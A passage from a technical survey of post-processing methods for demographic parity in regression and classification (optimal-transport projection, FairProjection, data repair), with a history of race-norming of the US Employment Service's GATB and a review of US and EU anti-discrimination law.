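
Wang and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the original model, requiring only that its average squared error shrink. They show that the squared error of the estimated quantile functions then shrinks at the same rate, up to an added term of order 1/n, where n is the number of people in the calibration sample. They still assume limits on the density. They prove that the final predictions converge but give no rate.

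### When post-processing is optimal

Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, shows that fitting an accurate model first and correcting it afterwards is often no worse, by the standard of minimax optimality, than learning a predictor that satisfies parity directly. An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case error over a given class of possible distributions. Earlier proofs of minimax optimality under parity, including one by Chzhen and Schreuder that also covers partial parity, relied on particular linear models with normally distributed features. Fukuchi instead proves a meta-theorem that converts known results about ordinary regression into results about regression under parity.

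Let E(n) be the best worst-case squared error in ordinary regression with n people, and E_DP(n) the corresponding error in estimating g* under parity. With population shares as weights, the theorem is

E(n) ≤ E_DP(n) ≤ C [ L² Σ_s p_s E(n_s) + (ñ / ln ñ)^(−α/(α+β)) ]

The left side means that parity never makes learning easier. On the right, the first term is the error of ordinary regression in each group. The second is the error in estimating the transport maps, the functions that convert each group's old scores to the new ones. L limits how steep or flat these maps can be, and ñ is the smallest value of n_s/p_s, which is roughly the total sample size if every group is represented in proportion. A large α means that simple functions approximate the maps well, while a large β means that the number of candidate functions grows quickly as the approximation improves.

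If ordinary regression is the harder of the two problems, its error dominates the right side and matches the left side up to a constant. Post-processing an optimal regression is then optimal under parity as well. This is the usual situation with many features, because η depends on all of them while a transport map has a single input, the score. Suppose η depends on five features, and both η and the maps have two derivatives. Ignoring logarithms, the squared error of the regression shrinks like n^(−4/9) and that of the maps like n^(−4/5). A hundred times as much data reduces the first error by a factor of about 8 and the second by a factor of about 40. (The paper's formula for the regression rate lacks a factor of 2 in the exponent, which the standard result for squared error has.)

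The error in estimating the maps can dominate when the regression is easy to estimate. A linear model with a few features has a squared error of order 1/n, but if the maps have only one derivative, their error is of order n^(−2/3). A thousand times as much data then reduces the regression error by a factor of 1,000 but the map error by a factor of only 100. The theorem's upper and lower bounds no longer match in this case, so it doesn't establish that post-processing is optimal.

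Fukuchi's theorem improves on the 2020 accuracy bound by requiring only an average squared error for the original model and by replacing the limits on the density with weaker conditions. Fukuchi also presents a faster rate as an improvement, but the rates differ because Fukuchi measures squared error and Chzhen and colleagues measure absolute error. Fukuchi's error can shrink faster than n^(−1/2), which the 2020 bound does not allow. However, an absolute error of n^(−1/2) corresponds to a squared error of about 1/n, and the transport term in Fukuchi's theorem never shrinks faster than that.

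The algorithm behind the theorem is also less practical than the plug-in method. It has to search for all the groups' maps jointly, under a condition that links them, which Fukuchi acknowledges may be hard to compute. Its parity guarantee is weaker too, since it holds only in the limit of large samples.

### The 2020 experiments

Chzhen and colleagues tested their algorithm on five data sets: violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the grades of 20,649 law students, grades in a national survey of young people, the grades of 649 Portuguese school students, and the grades of 5,000 students at an unnamed university. The sensitive attribute was race in the first three and gender in the last two. They split each data set 30 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and measured the mean squared error and the largest gap between the groups' distribution functions. The results for random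 forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees, were:

| Data set | Error before | Error after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | .020 | .033 | .45 | .08 |
| Law school | .046 | .064 | .11 | .02 |
| Youth survey | .055 | .070 | .55 | .03 |
| Portuguese students | 3.59 | 4.18 | .45 | .02 |
| University | 1.31 | 1.49 | .10 | .01 |

Error rose by between 14% and 65%, and most of the gap disappeared. When both were applied to random forests, the plug-in algorithm had about 12% more error on average than a 2019 method by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, and a gap about 53% smaller. With another type of model on the youth survey, a method by Oneto, Donini and Pontil had a lower error than the plug-in algorithm (.066 against .081) but a larger gap (.06 against .03), so the plug-in algorithm was not clearly the better choice there.

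Even a predictor that satisfies parity exactly will show a gap on a test set, because the two groups of test subjects are random samples. On the crime data, with about 600 communities in each test set, chance alone would produce an average gap of about .07, so the measured gap of .08 after projection is close to what exact parity would give. For the Portuguese students, each test set had about 195 people, and chance should produce a gap of at least .12, but the reported gap is .02, possibly because the test students also served as unlabeled data when the algorithm estimated the ranks. The algorithm allows this, since it doesn't use their outcomes, but the gap would then be smaller than it would be for new students.

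The increase in error on the law school data also seems too large to come from parity alone. When scores run from 0 to 1, the squared Wasserstein distance between two groups can't exceed the largest gap between their distribution functions, here .11. In the version of the data that Le Nhat and colleagues use, 92% of the students are white, so p_A p_B is about .07. If the 2020 version was similar and the random forest was close to η, parity should have added less than .01 to the error, but the error rose by .018. Estimation error may explain the rest. The way the researchers chose each model's settings may also contribute, because among models with nearly the best accuracy they favored those with small gaps between the groups.

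### Newer tests and a different estimator

Results on larger data sets are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 working adults in California, using census data from 2018. They trained the model on 40% of the records, estimated the correction on 30% and tested it on the rest. Enforcing exact parity on the second sample reduced the Wasserstein gap between white and non-white adults in the test sample by more than 90%. R², the share of the variation in log income that the model explains, was 0.5817 before the correction and fell by only 0.0078. Accuracy fell so little because the two groups' predictions were already close. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.19, so by the formula for two groups the extra risk is at most a quarter of 0.19², or about 0.009.

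The results were weaker with three groups. Among 172,850 white, Black and Asian adults, the largest gap between any two groups fell by 70.7%, from 0.2789 to 0.0817, and R² fell by 0.0099. The largest gap was between Black and Asian adults, so a check that compared each minority only with the white majority would have missed it. In both tests, the corrected curves matched almost perfectly on the sample the researchers used to fit them. The remaining gap came from applying ranks estimated on one sample to different people, so a firm that checks parity only on its fitting sample will underestimate the gap among other people. Each test used a single random split, so the size of the remaining gap is rather uncertain.

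Feng and colleagues fit one common function to everyone instead of a separate quantile function for each group, which they warn can be unstable for small groups. They convert each labeled person's score to a rank within their group, pool the groups, and find the nondecreasing curve that best predicts the outcome from the rank. Under squared error this has the same target as the plug-in method, because the average outcome among everyone at rank u is Σ_t p_t Q_t(u). Data from the other groups can make the curve more reliable for a small group. But fitting the curve requires outcomes, and the ranks still have to come from each group's own sample, so the smallest group still limits how close the result gets to parity.

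### Where the guarantees fail

Even a large data set can leave little data for estimating a small group's ranks and quantiles. The law school data in the study by Le Nhat and colleagues cover 22,342 students, of whom 1,701 are not white. After the researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing and most of the rest for training, only about 400 non-white students remain for this. For a group of that size, the second guarantee of Chzhen and colleagues allows an expected gap of 0.30. Small groups also tend to have their scores changed most, so the firm may have the least data on the people whose predictions change most. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with group shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, closing half of the largest gap moved the smallest group's scores almost three times as far as the largest group's.

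Both parity guarantees assume that new applicants come from the same distributions as the unlabeled samples. Take the earlier example with normal scores, where group A has mean 50 and group B has mean 40. Suppose better schooling later raises B's mean to 44, but the firm keeps using its old estimates. It will still correct for a difference of 10 points when the difference is now 6. Group B's new predictions will average 51.7 against 47 for A, and the largest gap between the distribution functions will be about 0.20. If η hasn't changed, the firm can fix this with a recent unlabeled sample. A change in the population shares is less serious because parity holds with any weights, though the outdated weights reduce accuracy somewhat.

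For yes-or-no decisions, a change in base rates can break parity even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a classifier selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. It then selects 50% of each group. If the qualified share of group B falls to 30%, the classifier selects 38% of B, though its error rates still satisfy equalized odds. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies this type of change, in which base rates change within groups but the features of people with the same outcome keep the same distribution. It proposes estimating the new base rates first and then choosing the decision thresholds again.

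Errors in the group records are harder to repair, because the algorithm equalizes the groups as recorded. As an extreme case, suppose that A and B are equally large, everyone in A scores higher than everyone in B, and clerks record a random tenth of each group as members of the other. The members of B recorded as A fill the lowest tenth of the ranks in recorded A, and the members of A recorded as B fill the highest tenth in recorded B. The projection gives both recorded groups the same distribution, but a gap of 0.2 remains between the real groups. Collecting more data with the same errors would not reduce it.

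Finally, a firm may care about several attributes at once. Parity between women and men and parity between ethnic groups do not together guarantee parity for, say, women of one ethnic group. The firm could treat every combination as a separate group, but two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups. With 10,000 unlabeled people, the average group would have 250, for which the second guarantee is 0.38, and many groups would be smaller. This approach does not work for continuous attributes. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026), the crime data have ten sensitive variables, including the percentages of residents who are Black, over 65 or foreign-born. Almost every community has its own combination of values, so it has no group to be ranked in. The study's target is parity of average predictions, which does not require ranks.

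## Other losses, yes-or-no decisions and other kinds of projection

The projection in the salary example measures accuracy by squared error, returns a number and changes only the model's output. A firm may prefer another measure of accuracy, have to accept or reject people, or want to change the data before training a model. It can still solve some of these problems using ranks within groups, but in others parity holds only in a weaker form.

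### Losses other than squared error

The rank-by-rank approach carries over to a broad class of losses, as Feng and colleagues show. All groups still share one quantile function of the rank, but the loss determines which one. To find its value at rank u, the firm can imagine pooling everyone at that rank and choosing the single number that best predicts their outcomes. If C(x, q) is the expected loss from predicting q for someone whose original score is x, the firm needs the q that minimizes

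Σ_s p_s C(Q_s(u), q)

At rank 0.6 in the salary example, the pool contains two people from A with a score of 60 for every person from B with a score of 42. Squared error gave the pool's average, 54. Absolute error, which charges |y − q|, gives the pool's median outcome instead. The median depends on how widely actual salaries scatter around the predictions. With normally distributed scatter, the results are:

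| Standard deviation of the scatter | Best common value under absolute error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 56.6 |
| 10 | 54.8 |
| 20 | 54.2 |

When there is little scatter, two thirds of the pool's salaries are close to 60, so the median is too, and group B receives nearly the whole adjustment. This median has no general closed-form formula. The firm can't calculate it from the scores alone and has to fit the common function to actual outcomes.

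Some other losses lead to the same weighted average as squared error. Engineers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The best prediction for a pool is then the share of positive outcomes in it, so the projection averages the groups' probabilities. Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, predicts the logarithm of the expected count, but the projection still averages the counts themselves. If people at the same rank have expected counts of 4 in A and 1 in B, the best common count is 3, their weighted average. Averaging the logarithms instead would give about 2.5.

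The theorem has two main conditions. One is that as the original score rises, the risk of a higher prediction must fall relative to that of a lower one, which holds for all the losses above. The other is that the outcome may depend on the features and the group only through the original score, and this can fail. Suppose two applicants both have a median market salary of 50, but the first one's offers are all near 50 while the second one's range from 20 to 120. Under absolute error, moving the second applicant's prediction by 5 adds less risk than moving the first's by 5, so the best predictor might treat the two differently despite their equal scores. Squared error avoids the problem because the extra risk depends only on the prediction's distance from η.

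Feng and colleagues tested their method on the crime data by predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the violent crime rate, with four groups defined by each community's predominant race. Over 100 random splits, their method had a lower loss than a 2022 method by Liu and colleagues, which picks the predictor closest in squared distance to an ordinary percentile estimate. The new method minimizes the right loss instead of squared distance, but it also fits one curve instead of one per group, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

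### Decisions at a cut-off

A score that satisfies parity gives equal selection rates at every cut-off. For a score that violates parity, *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) averages the gap in selection rates over all cut-offs. For scores between 0 and 1, this equals the average absolute gap between scores of equal rank. In the salary table, the average gap between scores of equal rank is 18, so selection rates differ by 0.18 on average over cut-offs from 0 to 100.

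Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) prove in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that projected scores can also give the best yes-or-no decisions. When the classifier knows the group and scores have no ties, selecting everyone whose projected probability is at least 1/2 gives the fewest errors of any rule with equal selection rates. This is less obvious because a yes-or-no decision needs equal selection rates at only one cut-off, so matching the whole distributions might seem to sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily.

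Suppose the firm predicts whether applicants would pass a probation period. Group A again has two thirds of the applicants, and each row represents a fifth of each group.

| Rank within the group | Probability in A | Probability in B | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

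Selecting someone with probability η is correct with probability η, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − η, so selection gains 2η − 1. Whatever share of each group the firm selects, it should take the people with the highest probabilities. Parity means that it must go equally far down the ranks in both groups. Including the people at rank u therefore gains

Σ_s p_s (2Q_s(u) − 1) = 2 Σ_s p_s Q_s(u) − 1

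This is positive exactly when the projected probability is above 1/2.

Without parity, the firm would select 60% of A and 20% of B, and its decisions would be correct for 69.1% of applicants. With parity, it selects the top 60% of each group, and its decisions are correct for 66.6%. The lowest original probability among those selected is 0.60 in A and 0.36 in B, so the rule in effect applies the same rank cut-off to both groups but a different probability cut-off to each.

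Gaucher and colleagues prove similar results for other performance measures, with only the cut-off changing. The F1 score, for example, rewards finding positive cases and penalizes false alarms. Maximizing it here lowers the cut-off on the projected probability to about 0.36, and the firm selects 80% of each group. If hiring someone who fails is twice as bad as rejecting someone who would have passed, the cut-off rises to 2/3 and the firm selects 20% of each group. The same projected score works for all these measures if the firm may use group membership; otherwise the best classifier has a different form.

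### More than two classes

Now suppose that the firm assigns applicants to engineering, sales or support. The model gives each person three probabilities, which have no natural ranking. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, solve this version with optimal transport directly. Assigning someone to a class with probability 0.45 is wrong with probability 0.55. This error is half the total absolute difference between the person's three probabilities and a prediction that puts all the weight on the chosen class. The error rate is therefore a transport cost, and its minimum under exact parity is

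min_q Σ_s (p_s/2) W₁(μ_s, q)

Here μ_s is the distribution of the probability triples in group s, and q gives the share of people in each class, which must be the same in every group. W₁ is the smallest average distance needed to turn μ_s into q. Unlike the common salary distribution, q can contain only pure class assignments.

The best rule adds a bonus to each class probability and assigns the person to the class with the highest total. The algorithm sets the bonuses separately for each group so that each class receives the same share of every group. Without bonuses, an applicant from group B with probabilities of 0.45 for engineering, 0.40 for sales and 0.15 for support would go to engineering. If the sales bonus in B is 0.10 and the others are zero, the applicant goes to sales. Ties may again require a lottery.

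If the firm knows the score distributions, this rule satisfies parity even if the original model is poor. If the model is also calibrated within groups, no other parity-satisfying rule based on its scores makes fewer errors. When the distributions are estimated, the parity gap shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's sample size and grows with the number of classes. Xian and colleagues tested the method on census data with five racial groups and five income bands, and on biographies from which the model predicted people's occupations. The method reduced the gaps considerably but did not close them, especially with many groups and classes. The researchers suspect that small groups had too little data.

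### Reweighting class probabilities

Information projection changes the measure of distance. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, use it in a method called FairProjection, which takes a trained classifier h and looks for the classifier g with the most similar class probabilities that meets a chosen criterion. One of their measures of similarity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The method minimizes its average,

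E[ Σ_c g_c(X) log( g_c(X) / h_c(X) ) ]

where c runs over the classes. The criterion must consist of linear constraints on g. For demographic parity, these require the average probability of each class in each group to be within a chosen percentage of the overall average. Linear constraints define a convex set, so the closest classifier is unique. It has the form

g_c(x) = h_c(x) · exp(v_c(x)) / Z(x)

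where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm finds one weight for each constraint by solving a convex problem, and the weights determine v_c(x). People for whom a class adds to the violation get a lower probability of that class.

When the features include the group and the criterion is demographic parity, v_c depends only on the group and the class. In a yes-or-no problem, the method then multiplies everyone's odds in a group by the same number. For the probation example and exact parity, the multipliers are close to 2/3 in A and 9/4 in B:

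| Rank within the group | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The average is now about 0.53 in both groups, but the distributions still differ. A cut-off of 0.8 selects a fifth of A and nobody in B, while a cut-off of 0.55 selects two fifths of A and three fifths of B. Selection rates are equal only if the firm hires each applicant by lottery, with the probability in the table. Few employers would do this, so a firm that uses cut-offs should check the selection rates they produce.

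But information projection can handle criteria that the projection by ranks cannot. FairProjection can enforce equalized odds or equal accuracy across groups, and the groups may overlap. In *FAIRRET*, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) sort common criteria by whether they are linear. Equal true positive rates are a linear condition. Predictive parity requires the same share of the selected people in each group to have a positive outcome, and it is not linear because any change to the classifier also changes who is selected. Fixing the common share in advance makes it linear, but this did not work well in their experiments. Using the distance to the Kullback-Leibler projection as a training penalty reduced violations of demographic parity and of equal true positive rates with little loss of predictive performance. For predictive parity, it usually made both the violation and predictive performance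 worse.

FairProjection took less than 12 minutes on 1.4 million records from Brazil's national high school exam, while a method that retrains the classifier repeatedly took almost four hours. On a survey of US high school students, it cut a measure of equalized-odds violation from 0.17 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Alghamdi and colleagues prove that with N people, the algorithm gets within about 1/√N of the best value of its optimization problem, but this result doesn't bound the parity gap among new people or the loss of accuracy. Xian and colleagues criticize the method for not establishing how divergence relates to error rate, and their own algorithm reached smaller parity gaps in their tests, most clearly with many classes.

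The classifier does not need a person's group as an input. FairProjection can use a second model to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, given the features and the outcome. Parity then depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### Removing what is linearly predictable

A simpler method is to regress the score on the group, subtract the prediction and add back the overall average. With a categorical attribute, this shifts each group's scores so that the averages match, which came close to full parity in the example with normally distributed scores.

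The regression can also leave scores unchanged when the groups' distributions differ. Suppose half of group A scores 30, the other half scores 70, and everyone in group B scores 50. Both groups average 50, so the regression removes nothing. Yet a cut-off of 60 selects half of A and nobody in B, and anyone who sees a score can tell which group the person belongs to.

*Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) describes the same limitation in terms of covariance. Zero covariance between a classifier's probabilities and group membership means that the groups have equal average probabilities. This gives parity if decisions are drawn at random with those probabilities, but does not guarantee it if decisions are made by applying a cut-off. The condition also applies to continuous attributes such as age, but does not rule out all dependence on them. A score that is high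 for the young and the old and low for everyone in between can have zero covariance with age.

Using linear regression to remove the part of each feature that group membership predicts leaves even more room for disparities. Suppose applicants take two tests. In group A, half pass both tests and half fail both. In group B, everyone passes exactly one, half of them the first and half the second. Each test has a pass rate of 50% in both groups, so the regression changes nothing. If the firm hires the applicants who passed both tests, it hires half of A and nobody from B.

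### Repairing the data

The method of Feldman and colleagues, which gives each feature the same distribution in every group, would also leave these two tests unchanged. Gordaliza and colleagues (2019) instead move each group's joint distribution of all features to a common barycenter. Any model that uses only the repaired features then satisfies parity, because its inputs have the same distribution in every group.

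The main advantage of repairing the records over projecting the output is that a data owner can repair them once, and other people can then use them to build models for pay, promotion or training without correcting each model. The model builders don't need to know anyone's group, although whoever repairs the record of a new applicant still needs to know that applicant's group.

However, repairing a record and then applying a model is one way to build a group-aware predictor that satisfies parity, so under squared error it can't be more accurate than the projection of η, and it may be much less accurate. For example, suppose expected pay in two equally large groups is the sum of two independent, normally distributed skill scores with the same averages in both groups. The first skill has a standard deviation of 2 in A and 1 in B, and the second has a standard deviation of 1 in A and 2 in B.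 Expected pay has a variance of 5 in both groups and already satisfies parity, so the projection changes nothing. Repair gives both skills a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group, shrinking one and stretching the other. A model builder who doesn't know the group can't tell which skill was stretched. The best predictor based on the repaired scores alone has an extra risk of 0.5, a tenth of the variance in expected pay.

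A joint repair of the features is also harder to compute, because people with several features have no single rank. The best repair may not be unique either. If the groups with the two tests are equally large, one barycenter keeps the first result and erases the second for everybody, while another does the reverse. Both move the data the same distance, but only one of the tests may matter for the job. Faster ways to compute barycenters are appearing. In *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025) process the data in small batches and report speeds 2 to 50 times those of comparable methods. In their tests on adapting models to data from new sources, barycenters computed with the outcomes consistently did better than those computed without them. The same may be true of data repair, since the outcomes show which features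 are most important to preserve.

Gordaliza and colleagues also bound the accuracy that joint repair can lose. According to Gaucher and colleagues, this bound covers only two groups and requires η to vary smoothly with the features.

| Method | Object projected | Distance | Guarantee if the distributions are known | Group needed at prediction time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity projection (Chzhen and colleagues) | Score | Squared error | Same score distribution in every group | Yes |
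| Projection under other losses (Feng and colleagues) | Score | Expected loss | Same score distribution in every group | Yes |
| Best yes-or-no classifier (Gaucher and colleagues) | Decision | Error rate, F1 score and similar measures | Equal selection rates | Yes |
| Best multi-class classifier (Xian and colleagues) | Class assignment | Error rate | Equal share of every group in each class | Yes |
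| FairProjection (Alghamdi and colleagues) | Class probabilities | Kullback-Leibler or a related divergence | Equal average probabilities within a tolerance, or another linear criterion | No, but then it needs estimates of group membership |
| Linear projection | Score or features | Squared error | Equal averages only | Yes |
| Feature-by-feature repair (Feldman and colleagues) | Each feature | Change in the feature | Same distribution of each feature, but not of combinations | Yes, to repair the record |
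| Joint repair (Gordaliza and colleagues) | All features together | Squared Wasserstein distance | Parity for any model that uses only the repaired features | Yes, to repair the record |

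## Predicting with and without the sensitive attribute

Most of the methods in the last table require a person's group as an input at prediction time. The closed formula for the projection uses it in the first step, which finds the applicant's rank within their own group. Two applicants with identical CVs can therefore get different predictions just because one belongs to A and the other to B. A US government agency scored job applicants in almost the same way until Congress banned the practice in 1991.

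### Within-group scores at the US Employment Service

The US Employment Service supports state offices that refer job seekers to employers. From 1981 it reported results of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) as percentiles within three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 National Academies report, describes the procedure. An office combined an applicant's test results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then converted each score into a percentile, using a table for the applicant's group, and referred applicants to employers in order of percentile. Employers received the percentiles but not the applicants' groups.

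In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 were both at the 70th percentile, so the office treated them alike. In another, a raw score of 300 put Black applicants at the 79th percentile, Hispanic applicants at the 62nd and everyone else at the 38th, according to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), a critical account of the practice.

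The Service believed that the GATB predicted performance in nearly all jobs, but it feared that employers would avoid a test with such unequal results. Black applicants averaged about 0.9 standard deviations below the majority, so a raw-score cut-off that selects 20% of majority applicants selects only 4% of Black applicants. Selecting by within-group percentile instead raises the 4% to 20%. When the Justice Department learned of the system, it threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the Service agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

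### The committee's case for adjusting scores

The committee compared two standards for a fair test. Under the first, which is close to calibration within groups, people with the same score should do equally well on the job, whatever their group. Under the second, which is equalized odds, people who do equally well on the job should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. The GATB failed the second standard but roughly met the first, though it slightly overpredicted the performance of Black workers.

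A small study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters shows the conflict. Supervisors' ratings determine who counts as a good or a poor worker. In the last column, Gottfredson simulates raising the Black carpenters' scores by about one standard deviation, so that good workers in both groups would fail at similar rates.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters, raw scores | Black carpenters, adjusted scores |
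|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who fail the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Poor workers who pass the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Those passing who are poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |

With raw scores, the test would have screened out half of the good Black carpenters. The committee argued that the errors of a weak test should not fall most heavily on groups that discrimination had already harmed.

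The size of the adjustment that this argument supports depends on how well the test predicts performance. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores and r the correlation between scores and performance, with both measured in standard deviations. If the test predicts equally well in both groups, the expected gap in performance is rm. That performance gap accounts for r × rm, or r²m, of the gap in test scores. Among people who perform equally well, the remaining gap is

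(1 − r²)m

The committee put r at about 0.3 for the GATB, so by its argument, 91% of the gap should be closed. Within-group percentiles close all of it, which is almost the same in practice. If the test were perfect, r would be 1 and the argument would justify no adjustment. The committee's reasoning therefore supports something close to demographic parity only because the GATB was a weak test, and it would not justify equalizing the scores of a very accurate predictor.

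The committee also thought that the adjustment made the scores only slightly less predictive of performance. In its main scenario, the correlation between scores and performance fell from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overpredicted the performance of Black workers, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such a loss trivial for an employer that hires one applicant in three, but more serious for one with ten or twenty good candidates for each job.

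Nevertheless, the committee wanted the system changed. It said that giving applicants their percentiles without explaining that each group had its own scale was deceptive. Employers might also assume that two people at the same percentile would perform equally well. By the committee's estimate, a Black applicant at the 50th percentile had a 40% chance of being an above-average worker, compared with 50% for a white applicant at that percentile. The committee proposed reporting this chance alongside the percentile and naming the comparison group. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified under either raw scores or within-group percentiles, so that nobody would lose a referral because of the adjustment.

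### Objections and the ban

The adjusted column in the table illustrates one of the main objections, that passing would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. After the adjustment, more than half of the Black carpenters who passed would be poor workers, compared with 13% of the white carpenters who passed. Gottfredson also objects that the remedy does not match the problem, because the test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race, but the adjustment raises the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. Since offices referred the highest scorers first, the higher-scoring members of those groups would benefit most. This mismatch is a serious difficulty for an argument based on test errors, but not for someone who wants equal referral rates for their own sake.

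Critics also accused the committee of presenting a political choice as a scientific finding and of underestimating the test's validity. A higher validity would make less difference than it seems, because even if r were 0.5, the committee's formula would still close three quarters of the gap. William Bradford Reynolds, then head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, went further, regarding within-group scoring as intentional racial discrimination that violated both the Constitution and the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

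According to Gottfredson, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission began threatening to sue large companies that did not adopt within-group scoring. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When the public noticed within-group scoring, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were struggling to deny that it required quotas. They agreed to ban score adjustments based on race, ethnicity or sex, and hardly anyone in Congress opposed the ban.

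### The same ranks on a different scale

Within-group scoring and the projection both start with a person's rank within their group. The Employment Service reported that rank on a scale from 1 to 100, while the projection converts it back into a prediction. In the salary example, the two applicants with a projected salary of $54,000 are both at the 60th percentile of their groups, so each would have had a GATB-style score of 60.

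Projected scores rise with rank, so both scales put people in the same order. An office that refers the top 50 applicants would refer the same 50 either way, provided that predicted performance rises with the test score in every group. The distances between people do change, as the earlier example with normally distributed scores shows:

| Standard deviations from the group's mean | Within-group percentile | Projected score |
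|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 47.0 |
| +1 | 84 | 56.4 |
| +2 | 98 | 65.8 |

The first step up raises the percentile by 34 points and the second by only 14, although both raise the projected score by 9.4. Percentiles are enough to decide whom to refer, but a firm that used them to set pay would compress the differences at the top. The projected score avoids this because it is in the units of the outcome.

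Another problem was that the Service took its ranks from national samples of people who already had jobs, rather than from applicants for the particular job. When the National Academies committee applied the tables to workers in 72 jobs, with a cut-off that accepted half of the nonminority workers in each job, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%. The committee recommended new tables based on applicants and specific to each job family.

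### What the law allows

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means neutral practices having unequal effects. The projection uses disparate treatment to reduce disparate impact. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote the disparate impact standard into employment law, but it also barred employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A model that reads CVs may or may not count as a test, but paying people by group-specific formulas would very probably be disparate treatment either way.

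In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer may still consider a test's effects on different groups while designing it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, note that group-blind methods fit this distinction between designing a test and acting on its results well, because they use group data to build the model but not to score individuals.

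Since 2025 the federal government has largely abandoned the disparate impact standard. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies not to enforce rules based on it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. The EEOC, the Justice Department and the Department of Energy withdrew their guidance on disparate impact that year. In July 2026 the Education Department removed the standard from its rules on race and national origin, effective immediately and without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Two months earlier, fair housing groups had sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over similar changes to its lending rules. The EEOC has also rescinded its decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC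 Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

These changes weaken federal pressure on employers to reduce disparities, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. The legal risk of using group-specific scores has also grown. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. If a firm used the projection and it lowered the score of an applicant from A, the applicant could rely on that ruling.

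The ban on unjustified unequal effects is more secure in the European Union, because directives require every member state to have one. But European law also limits preferences. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex.

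### How group-blind methods use proxies

A firm that is not allowed to use group membership at prediction time can still use it in training to look for a group-blind predictor that satisfies parity. Such a predictor can change the gap between the groups only through features that correlate with group membership.

In the extreme case, the features reveal the group completely, and any rule f(x, s) can be rewritten as f(x, h(x)), where h infers the group from the features. The new rule is formally blind but makes the same decisions. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect than the original. They also warn that blind methods give firms an incentive to collect features that predict the group, even if those features have nothing to do with the outcome.

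When the features reveal the group only partly, the method makes mistakes about individuals. Lipton and colleagues invented data on 2,000 job candidates whom past employers had judged on work experience alone. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and the women had longer hair on average. (The formulas printed in the paper give the long-haired group more experience, but the text makes clear that the men were meant to have more.) They trained a group-blind classifier with a method by Zafar and colleagues that penalizes correlation between decisions and sex. It selected men and women at nearly equal rates by favoring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got on experience alone, while several long-haired men with less experience gained them.

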